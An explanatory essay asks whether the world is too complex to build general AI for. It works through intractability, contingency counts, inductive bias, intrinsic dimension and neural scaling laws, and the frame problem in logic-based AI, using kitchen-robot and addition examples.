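# Is the world too complex to engineer general AI for?

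## What it means to say the world is too complex to engineer for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI) means a computer system that could do almost any intellectual work a person can do, including work nobody prepared it for. Some definitions are stricter than others. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey of a standing panel, defines it as a commercial product that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The product must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. One old argument holds that nobody can build general AI because it would face more situations than engineers could ever prepare it for. Critics have made this argument since at least the 1960s, when AI researchers mostly entered their programs'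 knowledge by hand.

A dishwasher shows how much easier engineering is when a machine works in only one environment. Its designers have to specify its inputs, which are the programme button, the door latch, and the temperature and level of the water. They also have to specify the environment in which it acts, which is easy because it is a steel box that they build themselves. The outputs are a valve, a heater, a pump and a detergent flap. Success is water at a set temperature for a set number of minutes. The designers don't have to stop a wooden salad bowl from cracking in the heat, because the manual warns users about it. People do the hard part of washing up, which is scraping, sorting and loading.

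A robot that is supposed to wash up in any kitchen has camera images and the pressure on its fingers as inputs. Its environment is every kitchen there is, and its outputs are movements of a dozen joints, in any order. To succeed, it must get the plates clean without breaking them, put them in the cupboard where this particular household keeps them, save the leftover cake but throw out the mouldy rice, and stop its arm when a toddler grabs it. The argument is that one could keep adding to this list. Each particular combination of inputs and circumstances is a contingency, and the robot's designers cannot list them all.

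### Three versions of the claim

Whether it follows that they cannot build the robot depends on what "too complex" means, and people who make the argument often don't say.

People who say the world is too complex to engineer for may mean that it is too complex for people to write down. No team could enter all the facts and rules needed to wash the dishes, partly because there are so many and partly because people cannot put much of what they know into words.

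Or they may mean that the world is too complex to reason over, which is a claim about computation. Even if somebody wrote everything down correctly, a computer would still have to work out which of its millions of facts matter when a wet glass starts to slip, and the time this takes might grow beyond what any computer could manage.

The remaining possibility is that the world is too complex to learn. A system that learns from examples, rather than from facts people write down, would need more examples than anyone could collect.

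Different evidence bears on each claim. If Cyc, a decades-long project to enter common sense by hand, fell short of its aims, that would support the claim about writing but would not bear on the claim about learning. A learned system that coped with thousands of unfamiliar kitchens would count against the claim about learning, but it would not show that anyone could have written down what it needed to know about them. The claim about writing could be correct and pose no obstacle to general AI, if there is a way to build general AI without writing that knowledge by hand.

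*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts published doubts about language models (systems that learn to predict text) along similar lines. Its categories are the claims that no computer could do the task, that a computer would take too long, that a model could not learn the task from a feasible amount of data, that such a model cannot represent the necessary mechanism, and that human language is not a computational process. No category covers the difficulty of writing the world down, presumably because a language model does not require anybody to do it.

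### Impossible, intractable, and hard in the worst case

In 1936, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved that there are problems no computer can solve, however fast it is. The standard example is determining, for any program, whether it will ever finish running. People who call the world too complex usually mean that the problem is intractable rather than impossible in this strict sense. A computer could solve an intractable problem in principle, but the time or memory required grows too fast with the problem's size.

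The usual cause is exponential growth. Suppose the robot's plan depends on ten yes-or-no facts about the kitchen (is the tap running, is the drawer shut) and its program checks every combination. Ten facts have 1,024 combinations, and each extra fact doubles that number. With 30 facts there are about a billion, which a computer that checks a billion a second gets through in about one second. With 60 facts the same computer needs about 36 years, and with 100 it needs some 40 trillion years. Faster hardware hardly helps, since a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only ten more facts in the same time.

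There may be a cleverer method than checking every combination, but for many problems nobody has found one that always works. For example, anyone can quickly check whether a school timetable meets hundreds of conditions, but no known method quickly finds a timetable for every possible set of conditions. NP is the class of problems whose proposed answers are quick to check, and a problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for everything in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, but as Guerzhoy stresses, this is an assumption, known as P ≠ NP, that nobody has proved.

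The phrase "for every possible set of conditions" matters because NP-hardness concerns the worst case. It leaves open how hard the typical case is, or the cases that come up in practice. The first problem shown to be hard in this sense, by Stephen Cook in 1971, asks whether any assignment of true and false to the parts of a logical formula makes the whole formula true. In the worst case, this is as hard as the timetable problem. Yet AAAI (2025), a panel report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, lists programs that solve this problem among the tools with a key role in real applications, such as checking that computer hardware and software are correct. These programs work because real formulas have enough structure for them to exploit. So a proof that "acting sensibly in the world" is NP-hard would rule out a fast method that never fails,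 but it would tell us little about how hard it is to act sensibly in an ordinary kitchen.

Guerzhoy also points out a problem for anyone who thinks that no physical process could tractably produce human-level language. The Earth produced creatures that talk, so if that was intractable assuming P ≠ NP, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This seems right, but it only refutes a very strong claim. Evolution took place across a whole planet over billions of years, and a process can be tractable in the theorist's sense and still require far more resources than any laboratory could supply.

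### Hand-written and learned systems

In a hand-written system, people enter knowledge about the world as rules, facts or equations. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes an example from the 1970s, when researchers asked doctors how they spotted bacterial infections. They turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules, so the program lacked anything the doctors could not put into words.

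In a learned system, the behaviour comes from adjusting many numbers, called parameters, until the system's outputs fit data or feedback. An early example is the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s. It adjusted the strength of the connections between simple units with experience. The same process works with a single parameter. For example, a system might predict how many minutes a kettle takes to boil by multiplying the number of cups by a parameter w, which its designers set to an arbitrary starting value of 1. Two cups then turn out to take six minutes. The system predicted 2 minutes, so it is off by 4, and its squared error is 16.

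Training changes w in small steps that reduce the error, using calculus to find the direction of each step. The error is (2w − 6)², and its slope at w = 1 is −16, so the error falls as w rises. The training program therefore raises w by 0.05 times 16, to 1.8. The new prediction is 3.6 minutes, and the error is down to 5.76. Another step takes w to 2.28. After enough steps, w settles close to 3, the number of minutes this kettle needs per cup, without anyone having typed that number in.

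A large language model has hundreds of billions of parameters and is trained on text. It assigns a probability to each word (strictly, each fragment of a word) that might come next. The error is larger when the model gave less probability to the actual next word, and the training program adjusts all the parameters at once to reduce the error. Developers then usually train the model further using feedback on whole answers, from people or automatic checks, but they don't write down what a kitchen is at any stage.

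But people still make choices. In the kettle case, somebody decided that the input was the number of cups, that a single multiplication would do, and that squared error was the right measure of failure. Roitblat (2025) emphasises this human role in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*. He argues that current models have an "anthropogenic debt" because people supply the well-structured problems, the architecture and the training data, leaving the model only simple computations to perform. A good fit to the data also does not guarantee generalisation, which is good performance on cases outside the data. For example, the kettle parameter would be wrong for a different kettle.

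### Who has held which version

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Guerzhoy classifies this as a claim that a task is not computable. But Lovelace was describing a limit on what people know how to order, which fits at least as well with the claim that the world is too complex to write down. The best-known defender of that claim against the AI of the 1960s was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that everyday human know-how does not break down into explicit facts and rules. Roitblat in some ways continues this argument, but applies it to setting up the problem rather than to facts about the world.

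The mathematician James Lighthill made the most consequential version of the claim about reasoning in a 1973 report for the British government's research funders, in which he blamed much of the field's disappointing record on the combinatorial explosion. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a subtler case in 2000, based on the frame problem, the difficulty of working out what an action leaves unchanged. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made the claim only if it is read broadly. They proved in 1969 that a single-layer perceptron cannot represent certain functions, and they suspected more broadly that networks with more layers would also fail at practical sizes.

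Most present-day scepticism concerns learning. Guerzhoy found that a surprising number of arguments are about learning once they are stated precisely. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, holds that human-level AI needs a world model (whatever a system uses to predict how its environment will respond) and that language models lack one. Large enough networks can in principle represent almost any mechanism, so the open question is whether they can learn a world model from text. Noam Chomsky and colleagues contrasted ChatGPT with a child, who learns a language from very little data. Iris van Rooij and colleagues went furthest, publishing in 2024 what they presented as a proof that learning cannot produce human-level AI. Other critics think that no equations, written or learned, can model an open-ended system such as a society.

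Claims about learning can be tested, and one test went against the sceptics. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller noted that the language model GPT-2 could not complete "Three plus five equals", and argued that no system that learns from text alone could do so. GPT-3, which came out the same year, could. Their wrong forecast suggests that it is easy to mistake the limits of a current model for the limits of its method, though one error about arithmetic does not settle what a system could learn to do in a kitchen.

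### What the systems do, and what researchers expect

Any version of the claim must now account for AI systems that work across a wide range of tasks. In October, *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) described AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, as doing valuable work in software and science, and AI as helping to build AI. The evaluation group METR measures how long software tasks would take a human expert and finds the length at which a model still succeeds 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute gives that length as 1.5 hours on April 20, 2026, and 3 hours and 6 minutes by May 8, when METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. At that pace, the May figure is surely too low for December. These results all concern work on a computer, which is a far more orderly environment than a kitchen.

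In the survey for the AAAI panel, over three-quarters of respondents nevertheless doubted that scaling up current approaches would lead to general AI, Fortune (2025) reported. The survey drew 475 people, of whom 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other embodied systems, so the figure on general AI may well be based on only a fraction of the 475.

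In a newer, smaller poll, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online between October 1 and 9, 2026, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Of these, 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said current methods are enough, and 26.2% said they might be. The drop from three-quarters in the earlier poll to about half in this one isn't evidence that opinion has changed, because the respondents were different and the earlier question was about "scaling up", a narrower idea than "current methods". Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

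The claim that AGI needs a breakthrough is also much weaker than the claim that the world is too complex. In the same poll, 22.3% thought that AGI already exists, and another 43.7% expected it within five years. Since 52.4% said that a breakthrough is necessary, at least 19 of the 103 respondents must have said both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it is here or close. Only 3.9% said that nobody can achieve it. LeCun, similarly, objects to one way of building it. Fortune (2026) reported that he told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that language models will never reach humanlike intelligence, but the 2022 paper in which he set out his objections is called *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*.

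I think these forecasts should have little influence on most readers, because small changes in a question's wording can shift the answers by decades. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio.hu, 2026) describes a much larger survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in December 2024, with 1,580 usable responses and a 10% response rate. The researchers who responded gave 2042 as the year when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 as the year when there would be an even chance of every occupation being automated. An occupation is presumably made up of tasks, so the two answers should be close, but they are 56 years apart.

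## Counting possible situations, and what structure does to the count

The designers of a kitchen robot can estimate how many contingencies it may meet, even if they cannot list them all. In *Exponential Contingency Explosion*, Haug, Marks and Dembski (2022) made such an estimate for machines in general. They measured a machine's complexity by how many sensors it has and how many environmental factors affect its performance, and found that contingencies grow exponentially with both. They argued that a general AI would have to be very complex, so its contingencies would eventually become too numerous for anyone to assess.

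### The contingency count

Their worked example is a washing machine with two sensors. One weighs the load (light or heavy) and the other measures how cloudy the water is (mild or dirty), which makes 2 × 2 = 4 contingencies. If the machine also has to work in cold, medium and hot rooms, there are 3 × 4 = 12. More generally, suppose that a machine has A sensors with s possible readings each, and that its surroundings have E factors with t possible values each. The number of contingencies is then

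t^E × s^A.

Since A and E are exponents, every extra two-valued sensor doubles the count. Twenty such sensors alone give a machine 1,048,576 contingencies.

Haug and colleagues then count designs. The washing machine may succeed or fail in each of its four contingencies, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible patterns of success and failure, and only one of them is success throughout. With C possible grades instead of two, the number of patterns is C raised to the number of contingencies. For 20 two-valued sensors and two grades, that number has over 315,000 digits. They call the patterns possible designs, but a pattern describes how a machine performs rather than how it is built, and they point out that several different machines could have the same one. The count therefore doesn't measure how long an engineer would need to find a machine that performs well, and Haug and colleagues state that they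 are not measuring the difficulty of design.

Cameras make the number of possible situations much larger. Haug and colleagues treat each of the 10,000 pixels in a 100-by-100 image as a sensor with 768 possible values, 256 for each of three colours. That gives 768^10,000, or about 10^28,854, possible images. This figure is too low. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value at the same time, so they should multiply the 256s rather than add them. That gives 256^3 = 16,777,216 values per pixel and about 10^72,247 images. The error doesn't affect their argument, because nobody could test either number of images.

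One real case from Haug and colleagues suggests that the number of possible situations is only loosely related to the work of handling them. On the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, IBM's Watson program repeated a human contestant's answer that the host had just ruled wrong. The programmers had overlooked an environmental factor, whether a rival has already tried the answer. Adding this yes-or-no factor doubles Watson's contingencies, but the fix is a single rule that excludes rejected answers, and Haug and colleagues agree that it looks easy. Other oversights on their list had far worse consequences, including that of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

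Haug and colleagues' main structural remedy is to build machines from loosely connected parts. If engineers can judge each sensor's contribution separately, they have s × A cases to check instead of s^A, so 20 two-valued sensors give 40 cases instead of about a million. They think the environment cannot be divided this way, so the total becomes s × A × t^E, which is still exponential in the number of environmental factors. With 20 two-valued sensors and 10 two-valued factors, a tightly connected machine has about 1.07 billion contingencies and a loosely connected one has 40,960, but ten more factors would multiply either number by 1,024. Haug and colleagues give little argument for treating the environment differently. The colour of a kitchen's walls and the height of its worktop presumably cause a robot separate problems, which an engineer could test separately.

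Haug and colleagues also admit that their image count is overstated, because most of the images in it are random noise that a camera will practically never record. They suggest counting only the images that compress into a small file. This is sensible, but the number is still unmanageable. There are about 10^24,082 different files of 10,000 bytes, which is a third the size of the uncompressed image. Even if only one in a trillion trillion of them were a picture of a kitchen, there would be about 10^24,058 pictures of kitchens. If the number of contingencies decided whether engineers could build a machine, excluding the noise would still leave too many for them to build it.

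An older result, the law of requisite variety, does set a minimum on what a controller needs. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave it that name in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Suppose a controller faces D different disturbances and has R possible responses, and that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The controller then cannot keep the number of different outcomes below D divided by R. With 1,000 disturbances and 10 responses, there are at least 100 different outcomes. To get the same good outcome every time, the controller needs 1,000 responses.

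This limit is real, but a machine can have an enormous number of responses without being large. A robot arm with 12 joints that can each take 100 positions has 10^24 postures. Many disturbances also call for the same response. For example, a dishwasher switches on its heater whether the water is at 15 degrees or 16. The difficulty lies in choosing the right response, and Ashby's law doesn't measure how hard that is. Ashby stressed that the world is full of constraints, meaning regularities that rule out most combinations, and that a controller can use them.

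### Why a small machine can handle many contingencies

A design can be feasible even if it has to handle a huge number of situations, as computer arithmetic shows. There are 2^128 pairs of 64-bit numbers, or about 3.4 × 10^38, and a circuit of about 320 logic gates (simple components that compute "and", "or" or "exclusive or") can add any pair correctly. It works like school column addition, but in binary. In each column, the circuit takes two digits and a carry, and works out which digit to write down and which carry to pass on. Five gates are enough for one column, so 64 columns take 320. Another five gates would add a column and quadruple the number of pairs the circuit can handle. Chip makers typically use more gates, but only to make the addition faster.

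The circuit also shows why building a machine takes a different amount of work from testing it exhaustively. A tester who tried a billion pairs a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all. An engineer who can see inside the circuit has to check eight cases for each column, or 512 in all, then confirm that the columns connect in the right order. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wanted programmers to work this way. As egdaylight explains on a blog about his work, Dijkstra rejected the view of a program as a black box and wanted to give programs an internal structure that would guarantee their correctness.

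So Haug and colleagues are right that nobody can test everything. This matters more for a learned system than for an adder, because developers usually cannot see a structure inside the learned system that would let them check it part by part, as they can check an adder column by column. The system may well work in nearly every contingency without its developers being able to say where it fails.

*Artificial Addition*, a parable by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), describes people who can add by instinct but don't know the rule for addition. Their pocket calculators look up sums in a giant table that experts have typed in. The table only covers numbers from zero to one hundred, so the calculators return an error for two hundred plus two hundred. Experts think that "Artificial General Arithmetic" is at least a century away, and everybody has a theory about what is missing. Some want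 to enter more facts. Others want a machine that learns the relations between numbers from sets of apples or by reading the Web. Others expect the solution to come from evolution, faster computers, brain scans, or neural networks that would add without anyone understanding how.

An addition table for zero to one hundred has 10,201 entries, and one for all 64-bit numbers would have more than 10^38. So the experts are right that they could never finish the table, but wrong to conclude that addition is out of reach. Yudkowsky argues that they lack one insight and keep looking for ways around it. Real processors can add large numbers because they treat a number as an ordered structure of bits rather than as an arbitrary label.

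The parable is a good argument against inferring from a long list that a machine is impossible to build. But it turned out to be poor advice about AI, as the 2023 reply *The world where LLMs are possible* concedes, because developers went on to build language models roughly by having them learn a vast network of relations from web text. The reply traces the error to using addition as a stand-in for intelligence. Language and induction are parts of intelligence but not of arithmetic, so learning from text is a strange way to reach arithmetic but was a much more promising route to intelligence than the parable made it look.

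Training a network instead of programming the rules by hand now works even for arithmetic. In 2026, the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that could add 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. There are about 10^20 pairs of such numbers. Claude Code produced a network with 6,080 parameters and Codex one with 1,644, and contestants have since built far smaller ones. *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, published in 2024, examined a one-layer transformer that had learned to add. Without being programmed to, the network had split the task into a separate stream of work for each digit, similar to working in columns, and it used different methods for the first, middle and last digits.

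Accuracy of 99% is still well short of that of an adder, which never makes a mistake. Addition is also about as orderly as a task can be, and nobody knows of a rule for clearing up a kitchen that is as compact as the adder's 320 gates. The adder shows that a huge number of contingencies doesn't by itself rule out a feasible design, but it doesn't show whether the real world has enough structure for a learner to exploit.

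### Why learning can need far fewer examples than there are inputs

Without any assumptions about structure, a learner can't use examples to work out the right answer in a case it hasn't seen. Suppose a robot has to learn to use three yes-or-no facts about the kitchen to decide when to stop its arm. The facts can combine in eight ways, and the robot has seen the right answer for seven. Of the 2^8 = 256 possible rules, exactly two fit all seven examples, and they differ on whether the robot should stop in the eighth case.

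David Wolpert proved a general version of this in 1996, one of the results now known as the no-free-lunch theorems. If every possible rule counts equally, all learning methods have the same average performance on cases they have not seen, so none beats a coin toss on yes-or-no questions. Wolpert and William Macready proved a counterpart for search methods in 1997. A learner can do better only if it has an inductive bias that suits the world it is in, meaning a tendency to prefer some patterns over others that fit the data equally well.

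The theorems assume that every rule counts equally. Sceptics sometimes take them as a proof that no general learner can exist, which relies entirely on that assumption. Haug and colleagues, who describe their analysis as consistent with the theorems, say that one should not treat all the columns in their table of designs as equally probable.

Micah Goldblum and colleagues made the same objection more precise in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023). The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A set of 1,000 cases, each with a yes-or-no label, can be labelled in 2^1,000 ways. There are far fewer short programs than labellings, so fewer than one labelling in 2^100 can be printed by a program more than 100 bits shorter than the list of labels itself. If every labelling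 counts equally, nearly all the weight therefore falls on labellings that are indistinguishable from coin tosses.

Goldblum and colleagues found that real datasets, unlike random data, compress well, and that neural networks are also biased toward simplicity. Even language models with random, untrained parameters assigned higher probability to simple sequences than to complex ones. Networks designed for images could also compress data from seemingly unrelated fields, which counts against the idea that every new kind of problem needs its own inductive bias.

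In *Why Does Deep and Cheap Learning Work So Well?* (2017), Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick proposed that the world is so compressible because of its physics. The formulas that govern physical systems tend to be simple polynomials, things mostly affect what is next to them, and the same laws hold everywhere. For a greyscale image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, a model with a separate parameter for each pair of pixels needs about 500 billion parameters. If the model only has to relate neighbouring pixels, it needs about two million. If the relation is also the same all over the image, it needs two, one for horizontal neighbours and one for vertical ones.

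This argument is stronger for how a glass slips than for where a household keeps its glasses. The laws of physics don't determine where the glasses go, so a robot has to be told or see for itself. But such facts mostly add up instead of multiplying, so a household with 50 kinds of object has 50 places to learn.

In 2017, Tomaso Poggio and colleagues explained a similar reduction mathematically. Many functions of a large number of variables are compositional, meaning they consist of simpler functions that each take only a few inputs. Suppose a function has eight inputs and is only moderately smooth, and we want an error of at most 0.1. Leaving out constant factors, a network with a single hidden layer may need about 10^8 units. If the function is a tree of two-input functions, a deep network with the same tree shape needs about 700 units, or 10^2 for each of the seven small functions. The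 exponent falls from 8 to 2 because it depends on the number of inputs to each small function.

In a 2025 position paper, *A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity*, David Danhofer, Poggio and colleagues argued that every function a computer can calculate efficiently has this form. If so, a deep network of feasible size could represent any skill that some feasible machine could have.

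That is an impressive result, but it doesn't show that training would find the right network. Encryption is the standard counterexample. A small circuit can encrypt a message, but if the cipher is good, nobody without the key can learn to imitate the circuit from examples of its inputs and outputs. Danhofer and colleagues leave questions about learning and optimisation open. Van Rooij and colleagues' claimed proof, the Ingenia theorem, also concerns whether a learner can find a solution that exists.

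### Intrinsic dimension and the price of accuracy

One can also measure how much structure real data have. Photographs of a plain plate on a plain table may contain 30,000 numbers each, but they vary in only about six ways: the plate's position in three dimensions, its tilt in two directions, and the amount of light. The number of independent ways data vary is their intrinsic dimension.

A common way to estimate a dataset's intrinsic dimension uses each data point's two nearest neighbours. In few dimensions, the second neighbour is often much farther away than the first, but in many dimensions the two distances are nearly equal. The median ratio between them is 2^(1/d), where d is the dimension, so it is about 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.02 in 40.

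In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021), Phillip Pope and colleagues used a related method to estimate the dimension of standard image collections. ImageNet pictures have about 150,000 numbers each at the usual resolution, and the team estimated their dimension at between 26 and 43, depending on how many neighbours they used. CIFAR-10 pictures are smaller, with 3,072 numbers each, and the estimates were between 13 and 26.

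Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, connected this number to the cost of learning. The loss of a network (its average error, by the measure used in training) often falls as a power of its number of parameters N. They argued that for common types of network and loss

loss ∝ N^(−α), with α ≈ 4/d.

Suppose the network divides the d-dimensional space of the data into N small cells with sides of length s, so N is proportional to 1/s^d. Within each cell, it fits a flat surface to the true function. If the function is smooth, the flat surface has an error proportional to s², so the squared error is proportional to s⁴, and therefore to N^(−4/d).

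Halving the squared error therefore takes 2^(d/4) times as many parameters, which is 2² = 4 times as many for d = 8 and 2^10 = 1,024 times as many for d = 40. Halving the typical error means quartering its square, which takes 16 times as many parameters for d = 8 and about a million times as many for d = 40. The number of parameters still grows exponentially, as Haug and colleagues worried, but with the intrinsic dimension. If the raw number of measurements mattered instead, halving the squared error on CIFAR-10 would take 2^768 times as many parameters, a number with 232 digits.

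*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument from parameters to examples. The distance from a new case to the nearest of D training examples shrinks in proportion to D^(−1/d), so under the same smoothness assumptions, the factors of 4 and 1,024 also apply to data.

### Where measurements fit the formula, and where they don't

The formula is most accurate in experiments where researchers control the dimension. Sharma and Kaplan created random "teacher" networks that used between 2 and 19 inputs, and trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate them. The measured dimension matched 4/α closely. In another test, they added the output of a teacher with three inputs to that of a teacher with six different inputs. The error then fell about as fast as it did for the six-input teacher alone, rather than at the slower rate expected for nine dimensions.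 The students had apparently learned the two parts separately. Haug and colleagues recommend this kind of loose connection, but here no engineer had to design it.

With real data, the match is less consistent. Sharma and Kaplan found good agreement for a simple image classifier on CIFAR-10, and other researchers' measurements on stronger classifiers also fit, with an exponent of about 0.5 and a dimension of about 8. That dimension is lower than Pope's estimate for the images themselves, presumably because a classifier can ignore details that don't help it tell a cat from a lorry. On three other image collections, the power laws were less clear. Bahri and colleagues likewise found that their student networks followed the formula, but the relation was "less clear" for networks trained on standard image collections.

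The theory fits language worse. An exponent of about 0.076 for GPT-type models implies a dimension of 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured 90 or more inside a small version of GPT-2. The theory allows for this because 4/d is only a lower bound on the exponent, and a function with extra structure is easier to learn. But a bound this loose is little use for prediction. The measurement is also uncertain, because the method is fairly accurate only up to about 20 dimensions and usually underestimates beyond that. The higher estimates for ImageNet are uncertain for the same reason.

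The cleanest recent test comes from particle physics, where theory fixes the dimension in advance. In *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict how likely various particle collisions are. A collision with n outgoing particles has 3n − 4 dimensions. Across 11 types of collision, the loss fell more slowly for those with more outgoing particles, and the exponents agreed well with a lower bound of 4/d, where d is the dimension.

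The exceptions were the collisions with only two outgoing particles. Bahl and colleagues suspect this is because the functions in these cases have sharp spikes, which a flat surface fits poorly even in a small cell. This could be a problem in a kitchen too, because the right movement changes abruptly when a toddler's hand appears. For one eight-dimensional collision, the bound was far too pessimistic. It implied that the network would need 560,000 examples to reach a target accuracy, but the network needed only 17,000.

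Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Symmetry without a manifold*, found another form of addition for which the formula has no input. They trained small networks to add on a clock with a prime number of hours (on a 23-hour clock, 20 + 5 = 2) and held out half of all the pairs for testing. In the exact solution, every point has the same distances to its neighbours, so the usual estimate of dimension fails. The loss fell exponentially as the network got wider, which is faster than any power law.

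A 23-hour clock has 529 pairs to add, and a 113-hour clock has 12,769, about 24 times as many. The network needed about 34 hidden units to get 90% of the unseen pairs right on the small clock, and fewer on the large one. The large clock also supplied more training examples (6,384 against 264), which probably helped. Each hidden unit has more connections on a larger clock, so the total number of parameters still rose, but by less than a factor of five.

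For language models, researchers have started to explain the exponents without intrinsic dimension. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) used only two properties of text to predict how the loss would fall with more data. These were how quickly the next word becomes more predictable as a model sees more of the preceding text, and how quickly the statistical links between words fade with distance. More data lets a model detect fainter links and so use words from further back. Trained models matched the predictions on two collections of text, though the researchers tested this only over a range of a few sentences.

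Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue instead that the exponents hardly depend on the data. They attribute the exponents to general features of how language models work, such as the function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities, and put the exponent at about one third for both data and model size. On this view, the structure of the data affects only the starting level of the loss, not how fast it falls. Their formula fits three families of language models well, but they present it as a hypothesis that needs more testing.

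Even the 4 in 4/d is open to dispute. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) derives 2/d instead, which would halve every dimension that researchers have inferred from an exponent. The paper gives the resulting dimensions only as order-of-magnitude estimates.

These disagreements make a large difference to the increase needed for a given improvement. For each exponent α, the table gives the factor of increase, 2^(1/α), needed to halve the part of the loss that training can remove.

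| Basis of the estimate | What increases | Exponent | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/d with d = 8 | Model or data | 0.5 | 4 times |
| 4/d with d = 40 | Model or data | 0.1 | 1,024 times |
| GPT-type models, in Sharma and Kaplan | Model | 0.076 | About 9,100 times |
| Short children's stories, in Cagnetta and colleagues | Data | 0.185 | About 42 times |
| Wikipedia articles, in Cagnetta and colleagues | Data | 0.141 | About 136 times |
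| Language models, in Liu and Gore | Model or data | 0.333 | 8 times |

Some of these factors are large, and a factor of 9,100 would be out of reach for most developers. But they are all far smaller than the number of possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^94 sequences of 20 words, far too many for a learner to see each one.

These exponents all describe average error on new cases of the same kind as the training data. They do not predict how well a robot will do in a kitchen unlike those it trained in. To measure that, researchers have to vary the number of training environments. An average can also hide rare disasters. If a toddler grabs a robot's arm once in every million movements, and the robot gets this wrong every time but everything else right, its error rate is still only 0.0001%.

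## Reasoning from a written description of the world

A machine doesn't need a stored response for every situation if it can work out the right one when it needs it. Many early AI researchers hoped to build general AI this way. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) proposed a program that would store its knowledge as sentences of formal logic and act once it could prove that a plan would achieve its goal. They divided the work into an "epistemological" part, describing the world in a form from which the solution follows, and a "heuristic" part, finding that solution. This approach fails if the world is too complex either to describe in that form or to reason over.

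### The frame problem

McCarthy and Hayes tested their logic on an example in which a caller looks up a number in the phone book and dials it. They wrote down that the caller has a telephone, that the other person is at home, that the caller knows a listed number after looking it up, and that dialling it starts a conversation. These statements didn't imply that a conversation would start, because they didn't rule out that looking up a number makes the telephone vanish or sends the other person out of the house. McCarthy and Hayes had to add that the caller still has the telephone and the other person is still at home after the number is looked up. They named this difficulty the frame problem.

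The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* has a smaller example with two actions. Painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving it gives it a new position. Suppose a red object is in the house, and somebody paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. A program can prove from these two rules that the object is in the garden but not that it is blue, because the rules leave open whether moving an object changes its colour. The program needs two more statements, called frame axioms: moving an object doesn't change its colour, and painting it doesn't change its position.

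Adding a third fact, whether the object is clean, and a third action, washing it, gives three effects and six non-effects to write down, because each action leaves two facts unchanged. With ten such actions and ten facts, there are 90 non-effects. A robot with 100 actions and 1,000 facts would need almost 100,000 frame axioms. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, put the number at about twice that, because a yes-or-no fact needs one statement about staying true and another about staying false.

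That is a lot of typing, but much less than it would take to list the exponentially many contingencies that Haug and colleagues worried about. The number of frame axioms is the number of actions times the number of facts. It doesn't double with each new fact, because a statement such as "painting an object doesn't move it" holds in every contingency.

The obvious remedy is a single default rule that an action leaves a fact unchanged unless there is evidence that it doesn't. Classical logic cannot express such a rule, because a new statement never removes an old conclusion, and a conclusion drawn by default must be withdrawn when there is an exception. Researchers therefore invented logics with defaults, but these had their own problems. In 1987, Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott described a case in which somebody loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a victim. A program that assumes as few changes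 as possible can conclude that the victim dies, but it can equally well conclude that the gun became unloaded during the wait and the victim survived, because both outcomes require the same number of exceptions to the default.

Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, found a way to stay within ordinary logic. Brachman and Levesque illustrate it with the fact that an object is broken. The first step is to collect every action that can make the fact true: dropping the object if it is fragile, or setting off a bomb next to it. The next is to collect every action that can make it false, which here is only repairing the object. Then the writer assumes that both lists are complete, and combines them into one statement:

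broken afterwards = (an action on the first list has just happened) or (broken before, and no action on the second list has just happened).

This is a successor-state axiom. It covers all the actions on neither list, such as opening a door or switching on a light, without mentioning them. The robot with 1,000 facts and 100 actions needs 1,000 of these axioms, plus one statement for each action saying when it is possible, so 1,100 statements instead of some 200,000. Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, notes that this count leaves out the statements that differently named actions are different actions. There are about 5,000 of these, one for each pair of names, but a program can generate them automatically.

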